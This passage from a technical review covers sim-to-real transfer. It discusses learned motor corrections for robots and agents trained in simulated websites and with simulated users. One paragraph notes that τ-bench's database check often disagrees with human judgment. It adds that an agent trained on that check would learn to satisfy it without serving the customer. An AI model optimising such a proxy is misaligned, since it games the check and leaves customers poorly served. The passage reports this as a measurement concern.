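Fey and colleagues ran a much fuller test in October 2026 with Contact-UAN. A UAN, or unsupervised actuator network, is a learned correction to a robot's simulated motors that needs no torque measurements for training. In Contact-UAN, it is a residual action model. The team recorded a Unitree G1 humanoid walking for 6.5 minutes while they varied how fast it stepped and how high it lifted its feet. They trained the correction on this data alone, then used it to train policies for running, pulling with a set force and jumping.

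The network's design makes it unlikely to memorise the walk. For each joint, its only inputs are the joint's speed and the gap between its commanded and actual angles over the last 60 milliseconds, and its output is a change to the commanded angle. It receives no information about the other joints, the robot's posture or the task. Joints with the same type of motor share one set of weights, so five small networks cover all 29 joints. The simulator still computes gravity, contact and the motion of the rigid limbs.

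Training replays about half a second of recorded commands at a time, and the starting state of each replay is hard to set. In the team's simulator, a foot sinks slightly into the floor, and the floor pushes back harder the deeper it sinks, so the foot must start at a particular depth to get the right force. Starting 2 mm too high roughly halves the force on the feet, and a tilt error of 2 degrees changes the floor's turning effect on the robot by about 45%. The simulated robot then drops or tips for reasons unrelated to its motors, which spoils the correction. Measuring the real foot's height more precisely would not help, because the right depth depends on how the simulator models the floor.

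The team therefore estimates the depth from the joints. Carrying weight changes how a joint responds to commands. A loaded knee, for example, sags below its commanded angle. The simulator can supply the depth that goes with each response, so additional networks learn the relation in simulation and then label the real recordings with estimated depths. In a sim-to-sim test, policies trained with the resulting correction stayed upright for 20 seconds in 96.7% of runs, compared with 49.8% when a cruder estimator set the starting states. Supplying the true values barely improved on this. The correction also cut the joint error in a replay from 0.072 to 0.018 radians when the starting states were exact, so its benefit did not come only from fixing bad starting states.

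On the real robot, the running policies each made five runs over a 9 m course at three commanded speeds, up to 2.5 m/s. The policy trained with the correction ran about as fast as the one trained without it and used 20% less torque. At a commanded speed of 3 m/s, the policy trained with the correction reached 3.13 m/s, while the other overheated the motors within seconds and triggered their protection. In the force task, the robot pulled on an elastic band attached to a force meter. The correction reduced the force error by 43% (±12 percentage points), with the largest gains at high forces. After extra training to jump higher, the policy trained with the correction landed safely even when someone pushed the robot, while the policy trained without it failed on landing.

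These results are good evidence that a motor correction learned from walking can carry over to harder movements, but weaker evidence against domain randomisation. Training varied the foot friction and added random pushes for every policy. Policies without the correction also had random joint-sensor offsets of up to 0.015 radians and shifts of a few centimetres in the torso's centre of mass. None of them had random motor strength, delay or gear friction, which are closer to what the correction learned.

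Fey, Margolis and colleagues (2025) included such a baseline in an earlier study, *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap for Athletic Loco-Manipulation*, which introduced the UAN on an arm whose gears have friction and lag that simulators model badly. They moved the arm's joints with square waves, sine waves and random noise, and the correction learned from these motions predicted an unseen throwing motion better than the alternatives did. They then trained throwing policies with each method and ran them on the real arm. Randomising the controller's gains, the friction and the armature produced unstable behaviour, even with a module that inferred the dynamics from recent motion. Fitting friction, damping and armature to the recordings produced promising throws in simulation, but they transferred less well to the real arm. The UAN policy threw farthest and had the smallest gap between simulated and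 real distance.

#### Larger gaps

Contact-UAN's sim-to-sim tests made the motors in the target simulator progressively worse. In the hardest target, each joint had two and a half times the usual armature, a delay of three steps and much more friction and damping. Uncorrected policies deteriorated sharply as the gap between the training simulator and the target grew. Policies trained with a correction learned from five minutes of walking in the target followed speed commands almost as well as policies trained in the target. Adding five minutes of running to the recordings brought little benefit, which supports the view that the network had learned about the motors rather than about walking. However, all of these changes act on one joint at a time, which is the only kind of error the network can represent.

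In the same target, Fey and colleagues also trained a learned dynamics model on about 33 hours of data. The best policy trained in it lasted 38% of a full episode on average, compared with 100% for the UAN policy and 33% for the uncorrected one. They describe the model as their best effort at adapting someone else's method. All its data also came from one policy, and models trained that way tend to make false predictions outside their data. The comparison still shows how much a correction gains from the physics already in the simulator.

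TossingBot shows the same thing with a much simpler model. When Zeng and colleagues moved the boxes to places not used in training, the real arm landed 83.9% of its throws using the formula plus the learned correction. It landed 62.2% using the formula alone, and 32.7% using a network that predicted the throwing speed without the formula.

This advantage depends on the quality of the physics. *A Residual Learning Approach for Unsteady Aerodynamic Load Prediction* (2026) withheld whole families of motion, such as sinusoidal ones, from training. A network that corrected a classical aerodynamic theory performed about as well on unseen sinusoidal motions whether or not training included other sinusoidal examples, because the theory already describes that kind of response. In one comparison, however, the advantage varied between training runs. The correction beat a network without the theory on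 every withheld motion in the best run, but lost on every one in the worst.

Some corrections for humanoids carry over less easily, so *From Experts to a Generalist* used a separate one for each group of movements when it extended ASAP's method. ASAP's network takes the state of the whole robot as input, so it can tie a correction to a particular posture or movement. This may explain why its corrections carry over less easily than Contact-UAN's. Dao and Fern aim for a simulator that is accurate near the states and actions of the current policy, rather than everywhere, and they suggest recording new data after each round of retraining.

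### When the load or the surface changes

A correction for a motor can remain right when the task changes, but a correction for friction between a block and a table is right only for that table. The corrected policy, trained with 2 N of friction, pushes the block with 3 N. On a smoother surface with 0.5 N of friction, the block accelerates at 2.5 m/s² instead of the intended 1 m/s². The uncorrected policy would have pushed with 1 N and accelerated the block at 0.5 m/s², so the correction triples the error from 0.5 to 1.5 m/s².

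In this example, the correction helps if the new friction is between 1 and 3 N. Below 1 N it makes performance worse, and at 3 N or more neither policy moves the block. A policy that observes the block's speed could recover in all of these cases if it had trained with varied friction, but training with exactly 2 N every time does not teach it to react to other values.

It therefore matters whether the correction includes the effect of whatever changes. If it describes only the motors, a designer can leave it alone and change the load in the simulator. Fey and colleagues did this in 2025 with their arm mounted on a four-legged robot. They kept a correction learned with an empty gripper and trained a lifting policy with a simulated weight of 0 to 10 kg in the gripper. The real robot lifted dumbbells of 2.3 and 4.5 kg above its body and held them. It also pulled a cart 10 m against 113 N of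 resistance, but moved one with 230 N of resistance only half a metre. The correction had already been trained on a range of loads, because all the joints shared one network and those nearest the arm's base had carried more weight than the others during recording. The trials did not test the robot without the correction, so they show that the correction remained usable but not how much it helped.

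*Beyond Domain Randomization* objects that motor models often fail when the whole system changes. That is true if nobody updates the rest of the simulator, since a network that corrects one joint can't represent a 15 kg load on the body. The objection is much weaker when the designer can measure the load and add it to the simulator.

#### A payload released in flight

Often the new load is unknown or changes during the task. Yadav, Ujjawal and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Coupled and Regime-Dependent Dynamics for Aerial Manipulation*, tested such loads on a drone with a two-jointed arm. Their physical model leaves out the forces that the arm and the drone exert on each other. A residual dynamics model, trained on five minutes of flight with each of three loads (0, 200 and 400 g), supplies these forces. A controller that continually replans uses the corrected model to follow a path.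 In tests, the drone carried either 300 g, which is within the training range, or 500 g, which is above it, and dropped its load in mid-flight.

Every method lost accuracy when the drone released its load. Models that continued to learn in flight then recovered, but fixed residual models kept larger errors. Extrapolation to an unseen weight can't be the only cause of those errors, because the training recordings included flight without a load. The path also changed direction after the release, which may explain part of them.

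The team's own model recovered fastest. A neural network reduces the last 0.15 seconds of motion to 16 numbers, and the predicted residual is a weighted sum of them. In flight, the network stays fixed and only the weights change. After each step, the system compares the predicted residual with the measured one and adjusts the weights. This update and running the network together take under 2 milliseconds. However, the model can represent a new effect only if some weighted sum of those 16 numbers describes it.

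Methods that infer a load from recent motion also lose accuracy beyond their training range. *Locomotion with Online Awareness of Dynamics for Precision Footholds* (2026) trained a walking robot's load estimator on loads of 0 to 8 kg and tested it with up to 12 kg. The estimator's errors in mass, inertia and the height of the centre of mass rose for the heavier loads, but it still estimated the load's horizontal position accurately.

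#### Learning the correction again

Recording new data after conditions change avoids the need to extrapolate. *HumanoidNDM* (2026) compared methods on a simulated G1 with added weights, altered joint stiffness or a slippery floor. Each method received 200 recordings from the changed condition. Averaged over five movements and three changes, ASAP's action correction reduced the error in the positions of the robot's links by 23%, and the paper's own learned dynamics model reduced it by 30%. A residual action model can therefore reduce error in a changed condition when it is given data from that condition. The test does not show how well a correction learned before the change would have worked.

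On the real G1, the same project adapted policies to a damaged arm motor, a bucket of water and elastic bands tied to the wrists. No one had to write an equation for the bands, which are much like the cord that pulls back on the block.

As a robot wears, engineers face the same choice between keeping an old correction and renewing it. *NeuralActuator* (2026) proposes recalibrating a learned motor model when motors differ between robots or operating conditions. Recalibration took 12 new recordings and about six minutes of further training. It reduced the error in predicted joint positions and left force predictions about as accurate as before. That seems little enough work to repeat as a robot ages, if someone notices when the old model is no longer accurate.

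### Effects that never appeared in the recordings

Bao and colleagues list changes in motor temperature among the effects that remain after system identification and could be corrected by a learned residual. Contact-UAN doesn't capture these changes. Motors heat over tens of minutes, so its 6.5 minutes of recordings cover little of the temperature range. More walking data alone would not solve the problem, because the network's input covers only 60 milliseconds of motion, too short to show how hot a motor has become. Fey and colleagues suggest that accounting for temperature may require a model of heat flow or additional sensors.

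A network restricted to a single joint also can't represent coupling between joints, where moving one joint of a real robot can change the load on another motor. However, the same restriction helped the correction carry over from walking to running. Fey and colleagues propose giving one network information about the whole body, though that would make it easier for the network to memorise particular movements.

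Giving the correction a physical structure can avoid this trade-off. If the block carries an extra 1 kg, the missing force is 1 N at an acceleration of 1 m/s² and 5 N at 5 m/s². A network that predicts the missing force must learn each of these values, whereas one that corrects the mass needs to learn only a single number, which is right at every acceleration. *Physics-Aware Sparse Learning and Selective Online Adaptation for Euler-Lagrange Robot Dynamics* (2026) applies this idea to robots whose parts affect one another. Its model learns separate corrections to the inertia, to the forces that arise from motion and to the remaining forces. In tests under conditions absent from training, such as a different payload, residual models without this structure had larger errors on a mobile arm and a flying arm, where the coupling is strongest. The structure helps only with effects that take one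 of those forms.

### Causes that leave no trace in the history

Yao, Chang and Chen (2026), in *World Translation*, object that residual methods and other learned models rely too much on recent motion to infer the many things that affect the next state but that the sensors miss. Recent motion does not show that a sudden contact is about to happen. Suppose the block sometimes hits a hidden stop, so that after identical histories, half the recordings show a speed of 0.3 m/s after the next step and half show zero. A model trained to minimise the squared error predicts 0.15 m/s, a speed that never occurs.

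A simulator doesn't have this problem, because it stores the position of the stop and computes whether the block hits it. Yao and colleagues therefore let the simulator take its step first, then translate the result into what the real robot would have done:

1. An encoder network reads the observation, the action and the next observation, and compresses into a short code whatever the first two could not reveal, such as an unexpected contact.
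2. A translation network converts the simulated code into its real equivalent.
3. A decoder combines the converted code with the original observation and action to predict the real next observation, which replaces the simulator's own.

Nobody can reproduce the same accidental contact in simulation and reality, so the translation network has to learn from unmatched recordings. The team adapted a method for translating images from one style to another. One network learns to distinguish translated codes from real ones, while the translator learns to make them indistinguishable. Translating a code to the real domain and back must also return the original code, which discourages the translator from discarding information about the contact.

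In sim-to-sim tests with hidden influences, this approach reduced prediction errors considerably. For a humanoid stepping on uneven blocks, the squared error was 0.035, compared with 0.119 for a network that saw only the current observation and action. For a four-legged robot carrying a loose ball, it was 0.148, compared with 0.298 for a strong model that used history. The gain was smaller for an arm under random outside forces, where the error was 0.401 compared with 0.515. A residual dynamics model gave mixed results, and its predictions soon diverged when it was run for many steps, partly because it could move the simulated robot into impossible contacts.

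The team then put a box on a real Go2 with a 5 kg ball free to roll inside it. With 20 minutes of recordings, World Translation reduced the error in turning speed from 0.25 to 0.18 rad/s. A policy retrained with domain randomisation had an error of 0.33 rad/s and used less power, which Yao and colleagues attribute to caution. Its training had added at most 3 kg to the body, so the ball's weight was outside the training range. They tested no residual method on the real robot, so the hardware result supports their method but not their objection to residuals.

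The objection also seems stronger against some residual methods than others. With a residual action model, the simulator computes each contact after the correction, so the model doesn't have to predict the contact from history. Yao and colleagues did not test a residual action model, but they suggest combining action corrections with their method. They acknowledge that overwriting the simulator's state can leave its hidden variables inconsistent.

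World Translation can't recover an effect that is entirely absent from the simulator. The simulated Go2 also carried a loose ball. Without it, the simulator's steps would have contained no collisions to translate. For the same reason, World Translation couldn't recover the effects of motor heat.

### Making a correction safer to extrapolate

#### More varied recordings

The simplest remedy is to record more of what the robot might do, so that less of its later behaviour is extrapolation. Random noise on every command works for an arm bolted to a table, but on a humanoid it makes the joints jitter and shakes the whole body. *HumanoidNDM* instead adds slow random changes to the movement the policy is meant to copy. The policy keeps the robot balanced as it passes through postures near the intended ones. The system then adjusts the size of the changes according to how well the recordings cover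 the area around the current policy's path.

*Beyond Domain Randomization* collects its recordings with the finished policy, earlier versions of it and versions with moderate noise. It argues that the data need not cover everything, because each round of retraining can change the policy only by a limited amount. In its simulated tests, collecting the same amount of data with more policies gave much better results, which supports using a variety of policies. However, those tests used a learned dynamics model, which needs broad coverage more than a motor correction does.

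#### Limits on the correction

Limiting the size of the correction reduces the damage when the network receives unfamiliar inputs. Contact-UAN limits each change in a joint's target to 1 radian, or about 57 degrees. This limit is so loose that it stops only extreme outputs, and restricting the network's inputs probably does more to keep its corrections reasonable. Neither UAN study tests the limit separately.

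Yadav and colleagues limit how far ahead their controller relies on the learned correction. The controller plans 20 steps ahead but recomputes the correction for only the first four, then fades it towards zero. Recomputing it for more steps made predictions more accurate but took longer, so the limit is partly there to save computing time.

#### Noticing that the correction no longer fits

If a system can detect that its correction has become unreliable, it can learn faster, slow down or request new data. Yadav and colleagues' model estimates its own uncertainty. After a long run of accurate predictions, this estimate shrinks and the weights change only slowly. When several predictions at once miss by more than the estimate allows, the system raises the estimate again so that new measurements have more influence. The table shows how reliably this method detected a dropped load within half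 a second, in ten trials for each load.

| Load dropped | Detected | Trials with a false alarm before the drop | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 g | 6 of 10 | 1 | 140 ms |
| 300 g | 7 of 10 | 0 | 120 ms |
| 400 g | 10 of 10 | 2 | 80 ms |
| 500 g | 10 of 10 | 1 | 60 ms |

The changes the detector missed were mostly small ones, which do the least harm. It can respond only after the errors have begun, so it can't prevent the first mistake, but it does limit how long a bad correction lasts.

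#### Randomising around the corrected simulator

Randomisation and residual learning can also be combined. A designer who has measured 2 N of friction on the block could train with friction drawn between 0.5 and 3.5 N, always opposing the motion as real friction does. A policy that observes the speed would learn to settle on pushes between 1.5 and 4.5 N, so it could handle both smoother and rougher surfaces. However, 3 N would no longer always be the right first push.

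Both UAN studies combine the methods in a more limited way. In 2025 Fey and colleagues used the correction for the arm's motors and randomised the strength of the leg motors, the delay, the masses and the terrain. Contact-UAN did not randomise the robot itself but still varied the terrain, floor friction and pushes. This makes sense because recordings of a robot reveal a lot about its motors but very little about the next floor it will walk on. Neither study varied the correction itself.

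*TAM* trains a correction network to adjust motor torques on many simulated robots with randomised friction, payloads and other faults. It then keeps the network running on the real robot, while the original policy stays unchanged. The network is a residual policy in this report's terms, so it can respond to a new load without new recordings, but its training still depends on the faults the designers chose to simulate.

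#### Sampling corrections

Many corrections usually fit a few minutes of data, so training on only the best one ignores the uncertainty about which is right. *BayesSim* (2019) addressed the same problem for simulator parameters by fitting a distribution over them to real data, as DROPO does. Swift did the same for errors in perception.

*Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation* (Yu and Liu, 2026) samples parameters and residuals together. When the robot detects unusual behaviour, a neural network uses the last two seconds of driving to generate many plausible combinations of masses, friction, residual dynamics and errors in the terrain map. The policy trains in parallel simulators, one for each combination, while the robot is still working. If the samples are so varied that the policy learns nothing, a second policy can move them closer to their average.

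They tested this on a small wheeled robot with a broken axle, on snow, mud and wet grass. In nine runs at each of three places, it completed 19 of 27 laps (70%), compared with 14 (52%) when they sampled only the simulator's parameters and 7 (26%) when they retrained the policy on the real recordings alone. The advantage over retraining is clear, but the five extra laps from the residuals could be chance. The simulated tests are better evidence for the residuals, because leaving them out reduced performance for all five robots on both flat and rough ground, though only slightly for the humanoid.

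The evidence for sampling itself is less direct. For the simulated wheeled robot on rough ground, policies trained on sampled parameters achieved a normalised return of 0.69, against 0.50 for an evolutionary search that chose a single best fit. However, that search needed more time than was available on the robot. A method based on BayesSim also used samples but scored only 0.52, so sampling helps little if the estimated distribution is poor.

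The network learns from simulated disturbances what residuals look like, and Yu and Liu decide how those disturbances enter the robot's motion and observations. They don't have to list every possible fault, and the broken axle shows how useful that can be. But the samples still come from a family of disturbances chosen in advance, so drawing more of them won't produce a real effect that resembles nothing in that family.

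## Software agents trained in simulated environments

Developers also train language models to act as agents that search the web, use online shops or serve customers by calling software tools. The language model is the policy, which reads the task and everything that has happened so far, then writes the next action. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that this field treats its agents' fragility as a new problem, although robotics already has a framework for it and remedies such as domain randomisation. The comparison is loose, since a website has no mass or friction to fit, but transfer can be measured in the same way, by training an agent in a simulated environment and testing it in the real one.

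### What the imitations contain and leave out

Software agents are difficult to train on live websites. *WebHarbor* (2026) found that bot detection blocked about 38% of the tasks in one live benchmark, and that changes to websites had made 22% of the tasks in another obsolete. The project therefore built working copies of 153 websites. AI coding agents wrote the pages and databases needed for a chosen set of tasks, and volunteers compared each copy with the original and reported defects. An agent can log in, book and buy on these copies, and each copy resets in about seven seconds. The copies use static substitutes for some live features, such as interactive maps, and lack the changing content and personalised pages of real sites.

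Copies of websites can also be faulty. Of 26 early *WebHarbor* sites, 13 had visual defects and 14 had broken or shallow interactions. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) checked and repaired 500 generated websites, which raised the share of feasible tasks from 48.6% to 94.8%. Agents trained on the repaired sites did better on three other benchmarks.

*LiteResearcher* (2026) built a local imitation of the web for search agents. *MetaResearcher* (2026) says the imitation has about 32 million pages and argues that, because it never changes, agents don't learn to handle facts that change or sources that conflict.

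A language model can also simulate the environment. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025), the model receives tool descriptions, the history so far and an example run, then writes what a tool would have returned, without any real tool running. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) warns of "hallucination drift", in which the agent reaches states the simulator never trained on and the simulator's replies stop resembling those of any real system.

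*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a language model to simulate environments and scored its predictions against what real environments had returned. The largest version scored 68 out of 100 on software engineering but only 38 on web search, where the right reply depends on constantly changing content.

### Tests on live websites and real search

*WebHarbor* compared two agents trained from the same four-billion-parameter model with the same reinforcement learning method, one on 704 live websites and the other on 123 copies. The table gives their success rates in per cent. The first two benchmarks use live websites, and WebArena uses imitation sites that another team built.

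| Training | WebVoyager (live) | Online-Mind2Web (live) | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 60.2 | 47.0 | 26.1 |
| On live websites | 74.1 | 67.0 | 20.4 |
| On copies | 81.2 | 70.4 | 28.8 |

None of the 15 WebVoyager sites was among the training copies, so this is good evidence of transfer to unfamiliar real websites. The lead over live training is less certain, because the live-trained agent's scores on the two live benchmarks come from its own developers. The two agents may have been tested on different versions of the same sites, and the scores leave out invalid trials, such as blocked ones. WebArena avoids that problem, but it doesn't test agents on the live web.

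The live tests also provide little evidence about purchases and bookings, because 128 of the 139 Online-Mind2Web tasks that were valid for all three agents only required finding information.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* trained a search agent in invented worlds with fictional facts, then tested it on gathering information from the real web into tables. Its score for correct table entries rose from 34.0 to 50.3. The same starting model reached 45.6 when it trained with a live search engine instead.

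The invented search engine was deliberately unrealistic. Its result summaries never contained the full answer, so the agent had to open the pages, and by the end of training it did so 4.0 times per task, up from 2.5. For the agent trained on live search, the rate fell to 1.5 because real summaries were often enough. An unrealistic simulator can therefore produce a better agent than the real system does, if training in it requires a skill that helps on the test.

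Training against a simulator that only imitated the tools did not always help. On Tool Decathlon, a benchmark covering 32 software applications, it lowered the score from 32.4 to 31.5. Adding detailed instructions to the simulator raised the score to 36.1. Those instructions described the environment's hidden state, based on real runs, and told the simulator to produce errors and incomplete results. The improvement could have come from greater accuracy, greater variety or both.

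### Simulated customers compared with real people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct comparison of simulated and human users. It used 165 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent must change an airline booking or handle a shop order within the company's rules. A language model normally plays the customer. The researchers recruited 451 people to play the same customers with the same agent, and compared them with 31 language models in that role.

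The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Most general-purpose models made the tasks easier when playing the customer, because they gave details such as order numbers at once, stayed polite and rarely blamed the agent. They also differed from people in message length. Of the people's messages, 29% were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. When the team instructed one model to behave more like the people in the study, some of its habits became more realistic, but its overall score for similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

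The people were also role-playing, with no money or holiday at stake, so real customers may differ further. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found a large gap in coding and writing too, across 24 simulated users. Combining pairs of simulators with complementary behaviour was a first step towards narrowing the gap.

τ-bench counts a task as successful if the final database matches the expected one. People judged 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successes, and 33% of those it marked as successes to be failures or only partly successful. A more realistic simulated customer would not have fixed this scoring. An agent trained on it would learn to satisfy the database check, which is often not what the customer cares about.

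### Varied tools and unexpected failures

In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report the closest test of domain randomisation for software agents. They trained a three-billion-parameter model to call tools, and replaced about 4,000 clean training examples with altered ones. The sixteen kinds of alteration included typing errors, misleading descriptions and two tools with the same name. They used failures that occur while a tool runs, such as a timeout or a refused login, only for testing.

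When the first tool call failed, accuracy fell by 31.5 percentage points for a model trained on clean examples and by 23.1 for one trained on altered examples. Training on altered examples thus reduced the drop by about 27%, although the training did not include this kind of problem.

The details make this result look more modest. The number of failed cases dropped from 808 with clean training to 702 with variation. By the paper's percentages, cases in which the model stopped without making another call fell from 380 to about 240, while wrong calls rose from 428 to about 462. The model mainly tried again more often, though its new calls were also slightly more accurate, with about 52% right instead of 47%. After a failed call, the original model was right about 37% of the time, compared with 32% for the clean-trained model and 41% for the one trained with variation. Roughly half of the apparent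 gain therefore only made up for accuracy lost in clean training.

In a second test, the team left misleading tool information out of the training alterations. Accuracy under that alteration still rose from 18.8% to 23.0%, compared with 30.3% when training included it. *Bench2Robust* (2026) notes that the failure test always injected a single error, at the first call. The test therefore did not cover errors that recur or come late in a long task.

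*Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) reports a stricter limit. It varied how tools are presented, such as their names and input structure, without changing what they do. Agents trained on these variations with reinforcement learning did better on new combinations of the trained changes, but not on new kinds of change. The two studies may be compatible, because a habit of trying again is useful after almost any failure, while agents may need practice with each new way of describing tools.

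The learning method also matters. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026), agents trained by reinforcement learning kept exploring when a tool's reply redirected them, while agents trained to imitate examples almost stopped exploring. Both kinds handled simple format changes.

Simulating too many tool failures during training can harm an agent's performance. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) made tools fail at random during training, then tested the agents on tools that worked. Performance held up at training failure rates of up to 5% but dropped noticeably at 10%.

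### Using real records to correct the simulation

Developers can use records of real use to choose which variations to include. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) collected 177,700 tool replies, of which 24,510 were errors, sorted the errors into eight families and injected them during training. This resembles fitting the randomisation to data, although the records come from benchmark runs rather than customers, and the method deliberately overrepresents rare errors.

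Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, came closer to the residual-learning loop of correcting a simulator with real data and retraining the agent in it. They trained a language model on the users' side of logged conversations between people and chatbots, so that it wrote what a real user might write next. This model then played the user while they trained a small assistant by reinforcement learning. Other copies of the assistant were trained the same way, except that their simulated user was the same language model without this training, only prompted to play a user.

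In a study with 283 people doing writing tasks, participants preferred the assistant trained with the log-based user to the original assistant 58.1% of the time (95% interval 54.3 to 61.8%). They preferred the assistant trained with the ordinary role-player to the original 50.6% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

The team also tried giving the role-player a random description for each conversation, such as "Be Impatient". They left this version out of the study with people but tested it on WildBench, a set of real user requests with a checklist for each. The original assistant satisfied 51.1% of the checklist items. Training raised this to 53.6% with the ordinary role-player, 57.7% with varied personalities and 61.5% with the log-based user. Varied personalities therefore achieved nearly two-thirds of the log-based user's improvement without training the simulator on real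 conversations. The test somewhat favours the log-based user, because WildBench's requests come from the same collection of conversations as that user's training data.

The log-based user is close to residual learning, but it replaces the role-player instead of correcting its measured errors. The logged people were also talking to other chatbots, mostly in 2023 and early 2024. A closer equivalent would be to record people using the newly trained assistant, use the recordings to correct the simulated user, and repeat. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) records conversations with the assistant it is about to train, but a larger language model stands in for the people. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains its simulated user on human conversations but keeps that user fixed while the agent trains, so nothing corrects the simulation as the agent's behaviour changes.

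*Qwen-AgentWorld* trained an agent on simulated office and computer tasks, using either its own simulator, which was trained on records from real environments, or an ordinary language model as the simulator. On one benchmark, the agent's score rose from 47.9 to 55.0 with the trained simulator and was almost unchanged at 47.8 with the ordinary one. The two simulators were different models, so training on real records may not explain the whole difference.

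None of these studies compares a learned correction with broad variation on real users or live systems with all else equal. The choice may also involve a trade-off, since *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) notes that simulated users trained on logs are usually more lifelike but harder to adapt to new kinds of user.

### Lee's explanation for uneven progress

In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, Timothy B. Lee (2026) argues that gaps between simulation and reality explain why AI has become so strong in programming and mathematics but has changed other professions much less. Programming languages have exact rules, so code that works in training also works outside it. The proof-checking language Lean can verify mathematical proofs automatically. Most white-collar work, however, involves other people and the wider world,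 which Lee considers almost impossible to simulate. He therefore doubts the common expectation that AI will massively disrupt other professions in 2027 or 2028.

Some measurements fit his account. Simulated customers are too easy to deal with, and *Qwen-AgentWorld* imitates programming environments far better than web search. Suh and colleagues found that a more realistic simulated user helped most with creative writing and made no significant difference in mathematics or coding, where success depends less on the conversation.

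The best reply is that training does not require a faithful simulation. Search agents improved by training in simulated worlds where every fact was false, and an agent trained only on copies of websites worked on live ones. Real people preferred an assistant trained with a simulated user based on logs, even though Lee considers people the hardest part to simulate.

Automatic checking may explain the pattern as well as simulation does. Lean can verify that a proof is correct, but τ-bench has no equally reliable way to check whether a customer is satisfied. If checking is the limiting factor, making simulated people more realistic will not be enough.

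The gap can be large in technical work too. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates of the length of task AI can complete with 80% reliability with internal data from OpenAI and Google. The estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. These figures compare tests with real work, so they are only indirect evidence of a gap between training and real work, but they suggest that success on well-defined technical problems carries over less completely than Lee's account implies.

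The reply is weaker for long dealings between people. The successful transfers involved finding information, using software and getting help with a short piece of writing. Suh and colleagues could train their simulated user because a large collection of real conversations already existed. There may be no such record for a negotiation between two lawyers, and without one a simulated opponent would be largely guesswork.
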